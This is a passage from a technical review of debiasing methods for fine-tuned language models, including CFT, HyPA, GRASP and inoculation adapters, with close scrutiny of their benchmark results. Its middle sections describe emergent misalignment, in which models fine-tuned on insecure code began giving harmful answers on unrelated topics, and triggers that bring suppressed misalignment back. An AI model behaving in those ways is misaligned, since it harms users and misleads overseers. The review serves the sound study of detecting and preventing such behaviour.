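where c is the stable part of the text being classified and the sum runs over the low-level features Φ′ of other texts x′. The proof has five steps:

1. Intervening on the text means setting R₀, R₁ and Φ.
2. C is a function of R₀ and R₁, so setting them also sets C.
3. Once C is set, no other part of the text affects the label, so p(y|do(x)) equals p(y|do(c)).
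4. C and the label are still confounded, but only through Φ. Back-door adjustment for Φ therefore gives Σ p(y|Φ′,c) p(Φ′).
5. The texts in the data supply the distribution of Φ′.

This is the second half of the front-door formula, with Φ as the cause and C as the mediator. The first half isn't needed because each text has only one value of C.

Step 2 is questionable. In the graph, C is a cause of R₀ and R₁, and in Pearl's system setting an effect does not change its causes, just as moving a thermometer's needle doesn't warm the room. The step makes sense if the intervention replaces the whole text with one that has a different meaning, which is closer to what a practitioner would want.

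### Training and prediction

Yu and colleagues use BERT and carry out the following steps for each text in a batch:

1. Draw two other training texts with the same label.
2. Fine-tune one copy of BERT on one of them with the usual loss, while keeping a second copy frozen.
3. Pass the other text through both copies, which gives R₀ and R₁. Train a small network to extract C from each. Its loss is the squared distance between the two results, minus an entropy term that rewards varied outputs. Without the entropy term, the network could make the distance zero by giving every text the same C.
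4. Compute C for the original text from the fine-tuned copy, and compute Φ from its word embeddings. To get Φ, the method divides the text into ten patches, averages the embeddings within each patch, and then averages the patches.
5. Shuffle Φ among the texts in the batch. Train a classifier to predict each text's label from its own C and another text's Φ.

Φ is as long as BERT's output vector, and C is a quarter as long. At test time, the method computes C for each text, shuffles Φ within the test batch several times, averages the predictions and picks the most probable label. It no longer needs the frozen copy, so the final model is about as large as an ordinary fine-tuned one. In trials with 1, 5 and 20 shuffles, using more than one made the results less variable.

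Yu and colleagues use word embeddings for Φ based on the conjecture that fine-tuning picks up shortcuts mainly in a network's later layers. They leave practitioners to make other choices based on their knowledge of the problem.

### Two benchmarks with inserted tokens

For both benchmarks, Yu and colleagues added a visible clue to real reviews. They chose this over having a language model write biased reviews because each combination of correlation and random seed would have needed a separate, expensive set of texts. In each benchmark, they trained on 5,000 reviews per class and tested on 2,000 per class, with five random seeds.

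In Experiment 1, they attached meaningless suffixes to common words, as Veitch and colleagues had done, but made suffix and label agree 90% of the time in training. They ran the experiment separately on Yelp and Amazon reviews. As agreement fell from 90% to 10% in testing, standard fine-tuning's F1 score on Yelp fell from 92.9 to 49.2, and CFT's fell from 93.0 to 58.4. On Amazon, standard fine-tuning's score fell from 92.4 to 49.3, and CFT's fell from 92.4 to 56.4. CFT still did better than standard fine-tuning when they doubled and tripled the suffixes in the Amazon reviews.

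Experiment 2 combines reviews from both sites and inserts tags naming Amazon or Yelp. The appendix doesn't make clear how the site, the tag and the label are related. It states that 90% of Amazon reviews get the Amazon tag and 90% of Yelp reviews get the Yelp tag, with "label 1" in brackets after the Yelp platform. Read literally, this means the tag correlates with the site, and with the label only if the site and the label are correlated. The bracketed note seems to pair Yelp with positive reviews, since "label 1" meant "positive" in the first experiment, but the paper's motivating example associates Amazon with positive reviews. The sample review doesn't resolve this, because its tag is described as ending in "yyy" but actually ends in "xxx".

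The scores show that the tag was correlated with the label, because the score of a classifier on frozen BERT closely followed the drop in agreement between the two. They don't show whether the sites' real vocabulary was also correlated with the label. If every Yelp review had the same label, words about restaurants would still reliably predict that label after the tags were reversed, and the test would measure something other than attention to sentiment.

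The methods compared with CFT in Experiment 2 include two that use no causal model. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) averages a network's weights from several points late in training. WISE averages the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models, here in equal parts. The table gives F1 scores at each rate of agreement between tag and label.

| Method | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
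| Frozen BERT with a linear layer | 87.8 | 69.6 | 51.5 | 33.4 | 15.3 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.1 | 64.8 | 51.4 | 37.8 |
| WISE | 91.3 | 76.6 | 61.8 | 47.0 | 31.8 |
| SWA | 91.3 | 80.3 | 69.6 | 58.6 | 47.4 |
| CFT | 90.6 | 80.3 | 70.1 | 59.7 | 49.2 |
| C alone | 91.1 | 78.9 | 66.8 | 54.6 | 42.3 |
| C with the text's own Φ | 90.0 | 71.3 | 52.7 | 34.0 | 15.1 |
| Φ alone | 89.8 | 70.5 | 51.2 | 32.0 | 12.6 |

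At 10% agreement, CFT scores 11 points higher than standard fine-tuning, but about the same as random guessing would on balanced data. If F1 is treated as accuracy, the scores imply that when tag and label conflict, standard fine-tuning is right about 31% of the time, SWA 42% and CFT 44%. All three methods therefore still follow the tag in most conflicts.

SWA provides most of CFT's advantage over standard fine-tuning without needing a causal graph, second view or extra network. At 10% agreement, SWA improves on standard fine-tuning by 9.6 points, compared with 11.4 for CFT. WISE did worse than standard fine-tuning, but Yu and colleagues did not tune its default setting and suspect that its performance is sensitive to that setting.

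### Which differences are statistically reliable

Yu and colleagues used paired t-tests to compare the methods in Experiment 2. The table gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if CFT and the other method performed equally well on average. Values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

| CFT compared with | 90% agreement | 70% agreement | 50% agreement |
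|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | Below 0.05 (CFT worse) | 0.092 | Below 0.05 (CFT better) |
| SWA | Below 0.05 (CFT worse) | 0.969 | 0.624 |
| WISE | Below 0.05 (CFT worse) | Below 0.05 (CFT better) | Below 0.05 (CFT better) |
| C alone | 0.204 | 0.277 | 0.189 |

The appendix describes CFT as significantly better at 70% and 50%, but at 70% its lead over standard fine-tuning is not significant at the usual threshold. CFT does not differ significantly from SWA at either rate. With only five runs, the tests could easily miss a small real advantage, so they don't show that the two methods are equally good.

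Yu and colleagues did not test the differences at 30% and 10% agreement because they considered the margins obviously large. The margins over standard fine-tuning are large, at 8 and 11 points, but CFT leads SWA by only 1.1 and 1.8 points. The abstract of an earlier version, *Causal Fine-Tuning of Pre-trained Language Models for Robust Test Time Adaptation*, claims that the method "consistently outperforms state-of-the-art domain generalisation baselines". The later tests do not support "consistently" in the comparison with SWA.

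### What the averaging adds

The formula requires p(y|Φ,c), the label's probability given a Φ and a C that occur together. In training, however, the classifier sees each C with the Φ of a randomly chosen text. Shuffled this way, Φ carries no information about the label, so the best the classifier can do is learn p(y|c). Averaging then has no effect, because

Σ p(y|c) p(Φ′) = p(y|c).

In the running example, suppose C is the wording and Φ is the tag. For positive wording, a classifier trained on the real pairs gives the back-door average of 0.64. A classifier trained on shuffled pairs learns 0.80 for either tag, so its average is also 0.80. Both classifiers follow the wording, so shuffling is harmless in this case and even gives better confidence.

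Shuffling the tag does more harm if C also contains the tag, as it probably does in these benchmarks. If Φ held the real tag, the classifier could shift some weight to it from the tag in C, and averaging would then cancel that part. Weight shifts from proxies to a recorded source in the same way in back-door adjustment. The classifier can't shift any weight to a shuffled tag, so it relies on the tag in C as much as it would have without Φ.

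Yu and colleagues ran ablations, removing or changing one part of the method at a time, and cite the poor scores of the variant that uses C with the text's own Φ as evidence that adjusting for Φ matters. Those scores show that the classifier relies on the tag when Φ supplies it, but leaving Φ out prevents that just as well. The ablations do not settle whether the adjustment matters, because none of them tests a classifier that is trained on the real pairs and averages over Φ′ only when it predicts, as the formula prescribes.

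CFT scored higher than C alone, by 6.9 points at 10% agreement in Experiment 2. In Experiment 1, the lead at 10% was 0.7 points on Yelp and 3.0 on Amazon. If this advantage is real, the shuffled vectors may help by acting as noise. Training with noisy inputs is a common way to discourage a network from fitting individual examples too closely, and a network can keep relying on a shortcut partly by memorising the examples that contradict it.

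In another experiment that fits this explanation, Yu and colleagues took Φ from different layers of BERT and ran each version with three seeds. The table gives the scores on data like the training set and on data with the strongest reversal.

| Source of Φ | F1 at 90% agreement | F1 at 10% agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 89.9 | 49.4 |
| First layer | 91.1 | 45.4 |
| Fifth layer | 90.7 | 48.1 |
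| Tenth layer | 91.2 | 44.2 |
| Last layer | 91.6 | 46.8 |
| Standard fine-tuning, without Φ | 91.2 | 38.0 |

Word embeddings gave the best score under reversal, as Yu and colleagues expected. But the last layer, which should be the least suitable source by their reasoning, did better than the first layer. Every version beat standard fine-tuning by at least 6 points. If the content of Φ mattered as much as the theory requires, the layers should differ more, and in a clearer order. Replacing Φ with random numbers of the same scale would be a simple test of whether its content matters at all.

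The results for Φ alone also conflict with the graph. In the graph, a new environment changes only S₁, so the relation between Φ and the label should stay the same, and a classifier that uses only Φ should keep its accuracy. Instead, its score fell from 89.8 to 12.6, almost exactly as it would for a classifier that follows the tag. Yu and colleagues see this drop as a sign that Φ captures the spurious signal as intended, but they acknowledge that inserting tokens breaks their assumptions. The benchmarks therefore test whether the training procedure is robust in practice, but provide little evidence on whether the identification theorem explains its success.

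### When the advantage disappears

CFT's lead over standard fine-tuning shrinks as the training set grows. In Experiment 1's setting, CFT did better with 4,000, 5,000 and 5,500 reviews per class, but near 7,000 the difference was no longer significant. At 90% agreement, going from 5,000 to 7,000 reviews per class raises the number of counterexamples from about 500 to 700 per class, which was apparently enough to close most of the gap. Yu and colleagues expect that with a stronger planted clue, standard fine-tuning would need more data to match CFT. A practitioner who can label a few thousand more texts may get the same benefit without CFT.

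One way to test whether CFT's lead depends on the frozen model would be to make the two views identical. The distance between the two versions of C would then be zero whatever the network extracted, so that part of the loss would not train the network. If the lead disappeared, the frozen model would have contributed to it, but C might still not be the stable cause that the theorem describes. The frozen model could help even if C still contained the tag, because pulling the fine-tuned features towards the pretrained model's could limit how far training shifts them towards the tag.

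## Removing the confounder from the fine-tuning update

Fine-tuning adds an update to a model's pretrained weights. If part of that update makes the model rely on the confounder, a practitioner can try to find and remove that part. When the dataset records the confounder, the practitioner can identify the part with a second round of fine-tuning. Otherwise, they have to infer it from the structure of the update.

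### Subtracting an update that predicts the confounder

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the task vector, which is a model's weights after fine-tuning minus its weights before, τ = θ − θ₀. Adding several task vectors to the pretrained weights combines what the separate models learned, and subtracting one removes a behaviour. For example, subtracting the task vector of a model fine-tuned on toxic text made a language model produce less toxic text, with little change in fluency.

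Ding, Sheng and colleagues adapted this to data pooled from several institutions in *Tailoring task arithmetic to address bias in models trained on multi-institutional datasets* (2025). To remove a confounder in this way, the practitioner fine-tunes one copy of the model to predict the label and another to predict the confounder from the same texts, then computes

θ_new = θ₀ + τ_label − λτ_confounder,

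where λ sets how much to subtract.

In the running example, suppose someone has deleted the source tags, but the vocabulary still identifies the website correctly in 90% of reviews. On the log-odds scale, the wording has a weight of 1.39 in the best label model and the vocabulary has a weight of 1.52. In the best website model, the vocabulary has a weight of 2.20 and the wording 1.05. The wording has weight in the website model because favourable wording is evidence that a review came from the site with more satisfied customers. The table shows the result of subtracting λ times the website model from the label model.

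| λ | Weight on wording | Weight on vocabulary | Accuracy as in training | Accuracy after the reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.39 | 1.52 | 82% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.69 | 0.66 | 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 0.34 | −0.68 | 18% | 82% |

At λ = 0.69 the vocabulary no longer affects the classifier's predictions, but the wording also has only half its original weight, because the website model had learned some of the real evidence for the label. At λ = 1 the classifier favors the opposite of the label associated with the vocabulary. *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic* (2025) points out that scaling a task vector gives fine-grained control, but here a moderate error in λ creates a new shortcut.

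The example also assumes that subtracting weights subtracts their effects, which is true of a linear model but not of a transformer. One remedy is to train a linear approximation of the network around its starting weights:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · τ.

Updates to this approximation have additive effects, but the approximation usually learns the task less well than the full network. Earlier theory also requires different tasks to have different inputs. Removing a confounder doesn't meet that requirement because both updates come from the same texts.

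### HyPA

Sheng and colleagues use the ordinary network for the label and the linear approximation for the confounder. Their method, Hybrid Prompt Arithmetic (HyPA), freezes the model's weights and trains a soft prompt, a sequence of vectors placed before the text's word embeddings. With GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, they train 100 vectors of 768 numbers each. The model predicts a label by comparing its scores for two label words, so it needs no separate classification layer.

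The method has three steps:

1. Starting from an initial prompt P₀, train a soft prompt P_t to predict the label. The label update is τ_t = P_t − P₀.
2. Linearise the model around P_t, and train an update τ_c that predicts the confounder.
3. Use the prompt P₀ + τ_t + λτ_c, choosing λ by validation performance on the worse of the two confounder groups.

The formula has a plus sign, although the aim is to remove the confounder. If both stages use the same two label words, the right sign of λ depends on the direction of the correlation. At a training shift ratio of 0.2, texts with Z = 1 are mostly negative, so adding an update that pushes them towards the positive word cancels the bias. At a ratio of 5, the correlation is reversed, and the practitioner has to subtract the update. This would explain why one of the paper's illustrations, at a ratio of 0.2, uses no negative values of λ, only values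 from 0 to 0.8.

Sheng and colleagues compare HyPA with two simpler versions. Prompt arithmetic (PA) trains both updates on the ordinary network, and linearised prompt arithmetic (LinPA) trains both on the approximation. Two of the five tasks are the SHAC and hate speech tasks from the back-door experiments, with the source of each text as the confounder. The other three are:

- MIMIC: predicting from notes written in the first 48 hours of a hospital stay whether the patient died, with the patient's sex as the confounder.
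- CivilComments: detecting toxicity, with mentions of Black identity as the confounder.
- Amazon: predicting a review's sentiment, with clothing versus other products as the confounder.

The table gives the average AUPRC over five random seeds when the training correlation is exactly reversed. A random ranking would score about 0.5.

| Data | PA, ratio 0.2 | LinPA, ratio 0.2 | HyPA, ratio 0.2 | PA, ratio 5 | LinPA, ratio 5 | HyPA, ratio 5 |
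|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC | 0.864 | 0.610 | 0.919 | 0.581 | 0.667 | 0.654 |
| MIMIC | 0.413 | 0.511 | 0.443 | 0.451 | 0.518 | 0.509 |
| Hate speech | 0.453 | 0.454 | 0.656 | 0.497 | 0.560 | 0.532 |
| CivilComments | 0.534 | 0.536 | 0.788 | 0.706 | 0.566 | 0.751 |
| Amazon | 0.951 | 0.854 | 0.967 | 0.957 | 0.869 | 0.978 |

HyPA scores higher than PA in all ten comparisons, but by very different amounts. On CivilComments, the gain at a ratio of 0.2, from 0.534 to 0.788, is several times the standard deviation across seeds. The gain at a ratio of 5, from 0.706 to 0.751, is about equal to HyPA's standard deviation of 0.045. At the same ratio on SHAC, HyPA's standard deviation is 0.200, so the ranking of the three methods there is uncertain.

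LinPA does better than HyPA on MIMIC in both settings and on SHAC and hate speech at a ratio of 5. However, LinPA's MIMIC scores of 0.511 and 0.518 are close to chance, and it beats HyPA there at a ratio of 0.2 only because HyPA ranks patients worse than chance. No version of prompt arithmetic produced a useful classifier for the MIMIC notes under reversal.

### What HyPA's gains are relative to

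PA already tries to remove the confounder, so the rise from 0.534 with PA to 0.788 with HyPA measures the benefit of the hybrid scheme over another form of subtraction. It does not show how much HyPA improves on standard fine-tuning.

Sheng and colleagues also compare HyPA with established methods:

- group DRO
- Just Train Twice
- deep feature reweighting, which retrains the last layer
- invariant risk minimisation
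- domain-adversarial training, which penalises features that reveal a text's domain
- task arithmetic on all of the model's weights, in ordinary and hybrid versions

The paper reports that HyPA outperforms the established methods on nearly all of the five datasets and roughly matches full-weight task arithmetic with far fewer trained parameters. It presents these results only in a chart of average AUPRC against the number of trained parameters, so readers cannot check the exact margins. The comparison omits standard fine-tuning and the strong baseline that Tan and colleagues identified, subsampling to equal groups.

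HyPA's advantage over PA also disappeared in the largest model they tried. They repeated the SHAC and hate speech experiments with three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and averaged the results over both training ratios and the range of shifts. HyPA raised AUPRC from 0.818 to 0.843 with 0.6 billion weights and from 0.807 to 0.845 with 1.7 billion, but both methods scored about 0.913 with 8 billion. Ordinary subtraction may work better in the larger model, or the fixed prompt length may affect the sizes differently.

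Subtraction does not necessarily erase the confounder. Sheng and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict the confounder from the model's hidden vectors, and measured how much the difference between the two confounder groups lay along the direction that separates the labels. On SHAC and hate speech, the confounder stayed easy to predict at extreme values of λ but had less influence on the label. On MIMIC, both measures fell. Predictions under shift are therefore a better test of the method than whether the confounder can still be predicted from the hidden vectors.

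### Data curation as the confounder

Recording a confounder would not help if it takes the same value in every training example. For example, in 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it also began giving harmful answers to questions about ethics, history and personal advice. They called this emergent misalignment. GPT-4o had written the training examples under instructions to hide the vulnerabilities, as a malicious programmer would.

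Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, treat this as a confounding problem. The curator's intention, C, determines both the task T (writing insecure code) and the persona S (the malicious character in which the examples are written), so the graph is T ← C → S. Fine-tuning teaches both. They write the model's response y to a prompt x as a sum over personas:

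p(y|x) = Σₛ p(y|x,s) p(s|x).

A pretrained model adopts different personas for different prompts. Fine-tuning on the curated examples raises the probability of the malicious persona for every prompt, including those unrelated to code.

A control experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this account. When they kept the insecure code but framed the requests as educational, emergent misalignment did not appear, so the code alone was not enough to cause it.

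In the two-website example, a tenth of the reviews contradict the link between tag and label, but no example in the insecure-code data has the task without the persona. Reweighting by P(y)P(z)/P(y,z) would therefore give every example a weight of 1, and subsampling would have no rare group to preserve. Any method has to use information from outside the fine-tuning data, such as what the model learned in pretraining.

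### Finding the persona in the update

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues look for the persona in the update from an ordinary LoRA run. Singular value decomposition writes any update matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

ordered from the largest σ to the smallest. Each piece detects one pattern v in the layer's input and writes one pattern u to its output. They argue that the largest piece is the persona, given three assumptions about gᵢ, the gradient from training example i:

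- The persona is coherent. Its part of the gradient is aᵢu_S v_Sᵀ, with the same u_S and v_S in every example and only the strength aᵢ varying.
- The task is complex. Its average gradient μ is spread about equally over r directions, as when insecure code involves many kinds of vulnerability.
- The correlation is surprising. The persona's average strength ā is much larger than the size of μ, because the pretrained model did not expect the persona to accompany the task and has to change more to produce it.

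They also treat the final update as proportional to the sum of the examples' gradients. They then prove that

|u₁ · u_S| × |v₁ · v_S| ≥ 1 − 2‖μ‖/(ā√r) − a term that shrinks with more data.

A value of 1 means that the largest piece matches the persona exactly. If the persona's gradient is five times as large as the task's and the task is spread over 16 directions, the middle term is 2/(5 × 4) = 0.1, so the match is at least 0.9 in a large dataset. If the two gradients are equally large and the task is spread over four directions, the bound is zero and doesn't guarantee any match. More data does not reduce the middle term.

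### Blocking the persona during training

Their method, GRASP, has three stages:

1. Fine-tune with LoRA in the usual way.
2. At each place where LoRA changes a weight matrix, save u₁ and v₁, then discard the rest of the update.
3. Start again from the pretrained model. At every training step, replace each gradient g with g − (u₁ᵀg v₁)u₁v₁ᵀ.

The last step removes the part of the gradient that would strengthen the connection from v₁ to u₁. For instance, if u₁ picks out the first row of a matrix and v₁ the first column, the step sets the top-left entry of the gradient to zero and leaves the other entries unchanged, so the pretrained weight in that position stays the same.

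Concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025, instead acts on the model's activations, the vectors passing between its layers. It finds directions that represent an undesired concept and removes them during training. For a direction given by the unit vector v, it replaces an activation h with h − (v · h)v. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues object that the pretrained model may need that concept for the task. GRASP leaves the concept available and only prevents fine-tuning from increasing the model's reliance on it.

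The constraint is narrow, however. In the matrix example, fine-tuning can still change the rest of the first row and so produce the same output pattern in response to other inputs. GRASP can also hinder learning of the task, since in theory it can remove a share of order 1/√r of the task's average gradient, or about a quarter for r = 16 directions.

The derivation assumes plain gradient descent, but the experiments use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each update using past gradients. AdamW could therefore reintroduce the blocked direction. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues checked for this on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Averaged over 196 places in the model, the update's component along the blocked direction was 72% of the size of the whole update after ordinary fine-tuning and 1.5% after GRASP.

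### GRASP's test on insecure code

Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model on 6,000 insecure-code examples and sampled 100 answers to each of eight general questions. They counted misaligned answers with and without a filter for coherence. The task score is the percentage of answers containing vulnerabilities when the model is given 1,000 new coding prompts, and it was 39.9 before fine-tuning. The "labelled direction" method blocks gradients as GRASP does, but finds the persona by comparing activations on answers that a judge has labelled as aligned or misaligned.

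| Method | Misaligned, with coherence filter | Misaligned, without filter | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning, about 2 passes | 4.0% | 59.1% | 93.9 |
| CAFT, directions from principal components | 0.5% | Not reported | 84.8 |
| CAFT, directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | Not reported | 87.3 |
| Labelled direction, 1 pass | 0.6% | 1.0% | 78.8 |
| Labelled direction, 2 passes | 3.3% | 9.8% | 93.6 |
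| GRASP, 2 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.2 |
| GRASP, 3 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.3 |

GRASP eliminated misaligned answers by both counts and, after three passes, nearly matched standard fine-tuning on the task. With the same two passes, it kept 86% of the task gain, (86.2 − 39.9)/(93.9 − 39.9). The persona did not return after the extra pass, but it did after a second pass with the labelled direction, presumably because the model learned it in another way.

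The result depends heavily on the scoring (4.0% or 59.1%) because the unfiltered count includes incoherent answers and code that the judge rated as badly aligned. GRASP's lead over the better version of CAFT on filtered misalignment is small. Zero cases in 800 independent answers would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4%, and CAFT's measured rate was 0.5%. GRASP has a clearer advantage in task score, 92.3 compared with 84.8, although it used a third pass to reach it. The paper doesn't report variation between repeated training runs.

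### Medical advice and political drift

In the other two tests, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model for one pass over the data. The medical test used 7,049 conversations containing subtly bad medical advice. They wanted the model to keep giving such advice when asked about medicine without becoming misaligned on other topics. A judge scored from 0 to 5 how closely its medical answers followed the instructions behind the training data.

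The political test used 3,407 Reddit posts about personal finance, 70% right-leaning and 30% neutral. One score, from 0 to 1, measured how far the model's text on subjects such as immigration and healthcare leaned right. Another, from 0 to 5, measured the substance of its financial advice.

Both tests include two versions of activation removal that use the direction GRASP finds. One removes that direction from the activations during training, as CAFT does, and the other removes it only when the model generates answers.

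| Method | Medical test: misaligned answers | Medical test: follows instructions | Political test: right-leaning score | Political test: financial substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | Not reported | Not reported | 0.336 | 1.69 |
| Standard fine-tuning | 2.7% | 2.28 | 0.473 | 0.77 |
| Activation removal in training | 1.3% | 2.85 | 0.459 | 0.87 |
| Activation removal when answering | 0.3% | 1.18 | 0.416 | 0.82 |
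| GRASP | 0.5% | 2.28 | 0.397 | 0.99 |

In the medical test, GRASP cut misalignment to about a fifth without lowering the task score. Removing activations while the model answered cut it slightly more, but the model refused 65 of the 800 general questions, compared with 10 for GRASP, and did worse on the medical task. Removing them during training gave the best task score and a misalignment rate of 1.3%, compared with 0.5% for GRASP. These rates correspond to roughly ten and four answers, so the difference could be due to chance.

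In the political test, drift from the pretrained model's score fell from 0.137 to 0.061 with GRASP. The improvement in financial task performance that the abstract describes is only relative to the fine-tuned models. The pretrained model scored 1.69, well above GRASP's 0.99, so it would have given better financial advice without any fine-tuning on these posts. The experiment shows that GRASP can reduce harm from a skewed dataset, but not that it can preserve a useful skill, because fine-tuning taught none by this measure.

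Gilligan-Lee and colleagues state that they chose datasets where their assumptions plausibly hold. The tasks cover many subtopics, and earlier work found that a single direction controls emergent misalignment. The largest piece of the update was on average 2.3 times the size of the next in the medical tests and 2.8 times in the political tests. This fits a single dominant signal, but a simple task could also produce such a signal.

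If the correlation is not surprising, the theorem does not apply, but GRASP still blocks the largest piece, which may then be the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the direction before deciding whether to remove it. They also argue that blocking the wrong piece would have destroyed task performance in the coding test. This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence, because a model can relearn a blocked task through other directions, just as it relearned the persona. Running GRASP on the educational version of the insecure-code data would be more informative, because the method should leave the task intact even though that data has no malicious persona to find.

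### Shortcuts in the small directions

Sun and Troitskii (2026) reach almost the opposite conclusion in *Shortcuts in the Tail*. They believe the shortcuts are in the tail, the smallest pieces of an update. They fine-tune all of a model's weights, decompose each update in the same way, and keep only the largest 5% to 20% of the pieces. This spectral compression removes the tail without further training.

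The experiments covered three models with between 0.5 and 7 billion weights on CivilComments, MNLI, Quora question pairs and FEVER. The measure was the gap in accuracy between examples where the shortcut works and examples where it fails. Compression reduced this gap in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, by between 23% (on MNLI) and 68% (on CivilComments), while lowering accuracy by less than two points. The largest reduction is about threefold, smaller than the "up to five times" claimed in the abstract.

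Keeping the smallest pieces, or a random selection, gave a worse balance between accuracy and the gap, so the order of the pieces matters. But the shortcut can't be identified from the sizes alone, because they looked much the same for every dataset. Between 73% and 78% of an update's pieces accounted for 90% of its total energy (the sum of its squared σ values).

Another experiment helps to reconcile this with GRASP. Sun and Troitskii put a marker in front of every negative film review but no positive ones. The fine-tuned model relied on the marker and scored 51% on balanced test reviews. Compression reduced the shortcut only by moving the model back towards its pretrained state, which scored 88%. They conclude that the shortcut took up the whole update, leaving no separate tail to remove.

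Both papers are consistent with the idea that the largest directions of the update encode the stronger and more uniform signal. The malicious persona is present in every insecure-code example, while the link between identity and toxicity in CivilComments has many exceptions. The type of fine-tuning may also matter, because LoRA updates of various ranks did not show the pattern that Sun and Troitskii found in full fine-tuning. Whatever the cause, removing the wrong directions removes the task and keeps the shortcut, so the choice of directions needs to be tested on examples where the shortcut fails.

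Choosing how many pieces to keep requires group labels, although Sun and Troitskii describe the method as label-free. They chose the number by measuring the gap on group-balanced data, then reported the best result on the same data. They also acknowledge that some of the improvement may come from partly undoing the fine-tuning. Multiplying the whole update by a constant below one, as WISE does, would show how much.

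### Supplying the undesired trait during training

Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Inoculation Adapters* that if the desired behaviour is narrow, such as giving bad medical advice, and the undesired one is its spread to other topics, any method that limits generalisation will do well. This objection applies to GRASP's medical and coding tests. Users usually want the desired behaviour to generalise, so the paper pairs two traits that both generalise, such as answering in French and being misaligned, and tests whether a method keeps the desired one and suppresses the other.

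Their own method builds on inoculation prompting, which instructs a model to show the undesired trait during training and drops the instruction afterwards. An inoculation adapter replaces the instruction with weights:

1. Train a LoRA adapter on examples that show only the undesired trait, which can come from an unrelated dataset.
2. Freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the task data.
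3. Discard the first adapter and deploy only the second.

The frozen adapter acts as a bias-only model, but it combines with the second adapter inside the network rather than through their final log-probabilities.

In one of nine experiments, the task data were misleading recommendations about extreme sports, translated into French. The inoculation adapter was trained on 5,000 ordinary conversations rewritten to be misaligned. It suppressed misalignment more than inoculation prompting did, and the model answered in French about as often with either method. In another experiment, the training data were French answers written in a cipher. The model learned to speak French without reliably learning the cipher, although the training data contained no unencoded French. Inoculation prompting failed here because the model could not write in the cipher on request.

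Controls suggest that the adapter's content matters. A frozen adapter with random weights of the same size had no more effect than standard fine-tuning, and one trained on an irrelevant trait suppressed the undesired trait less. An adapter trained on unrelated text worked about as well as one trained on text matched to the task.

Across the nine experiments, the basic adapter strongly suppressed the undesired trait but kept less of the desired one than inoculation prompting did. Two versions with trainable gates, which adjust the adapter's strength for each input, kept more of the desired trait but suppressed less of the undesired one. CAFT did worse on average than this family of methods. The confidence intervals are wide, so Riché and colleagues make no claim about the size of the advantage.

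Inoculation prompting can also leave the trait hidden. Prompts that negated the original instruction, or only shared its keywords, brought misalignment back. The basic adapter added no such triggers in three experiments designed to find them, but the gated versions added some. A method that seems to remove a persona therefore needs testing with varied prompts. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues' eight general questions are a limited check.

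### Choosing features by instruction

Chung, Han and colleagues (2026), in *FiLoRA*, keep several updates and let an instruction decide how strongly to apply each:

W′ = W + Σ_g gate_g(instruction) × ΔW_g.

Each group g is meant to handle one kind of evidence, such as a film's plot or the colours of its poster. A small network turns an instruction such as "ignore the background" into a gate between 0 and 1 for each group. Training pairs instructions to use the real evidence with the true labels, and instructions to use the shortcut with labels derived from the shortcut, so someone has to identify the shortcut first.

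The gates had the intended effect. When instructions emphasised the real evidence, predictions were more sensitive to its gates (0.184) than to the shortcut's (0.071). When the model was instructed to ignore the real evidence, predictions were more sensitive to the shortcut's gates (0.153) than to the real evidence's (0.069). With updates grouped at random, the two kinds of gate had almost equal influence. When Chung and colleagues removed the shortcut features from the input, predictions changed less than with ordinary LoRA.

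These measurements show that a user can control the model, but they don't show that it withstands a change in P(Y|Z). The tasks involved film genres, emotion recognition from audio and video, and image captions, so FiLoRA's value for text classifiers is unknown.

### Which methods make a causal claim

All of these methods intervene on a model, but only HyPA and GRASP start from a causal account of the data.

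| Method | What it changes | What someone has to supply | Causal claim about the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| HyPA | Soft prompt, after training | The confounder's value for each text | The confounder affects both text and label |
| GRASP | Gradients, during training | A judgement that the largest direction is unwanted | The curator's intention affects both task and persona |
| CAFT | Activations, during training | Directions identified as undesirable | None needed |
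| Spectral compression | Weights, after training | Group labels to choose how much to keep | None |
| FiLoRA | Strength of each LoRA group | Instructions and shortcut-based labels | None; "intervention" refers to the model's internal pathways |
| Inoculation adapters | An extra adapter, during training | Examples of the undesired trait | None needed |

Even for HyPA and GRASP, the graph justifies less of the method than it does in back-door adjustment, where the formula follows from the graph. HyPA's graph identifies which variable to subtract, but it does not imply that subtracting a prompt removes its influence, and Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a theory of when it does. GRASP's theorem is about matrices and would hold for any signal that is coherent and much stronger than the task, whether or not a curator's intention caused it. The causal account therefore needs separate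 evidence, such as the educational control.

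## Checking that a gain is real

A higher score on a shifted test set is weak evidence for a debiasing method if a different random seed, better settings or longer training could have produced it. Researchers can check most of these explanations with extra runs of standard fine-tuning.

### The same recipe, run a hundred times

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on the inference dataset MNLI. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples. Every run scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary MNLI data. The table gives each run's accuracy on the half of HANS where the word-overlap shortcut fails.

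| How the second sentence reuses the first | Lowest run | Mean | Highest run | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words, rearranged | 5% | 28% | 55% | 12 points |
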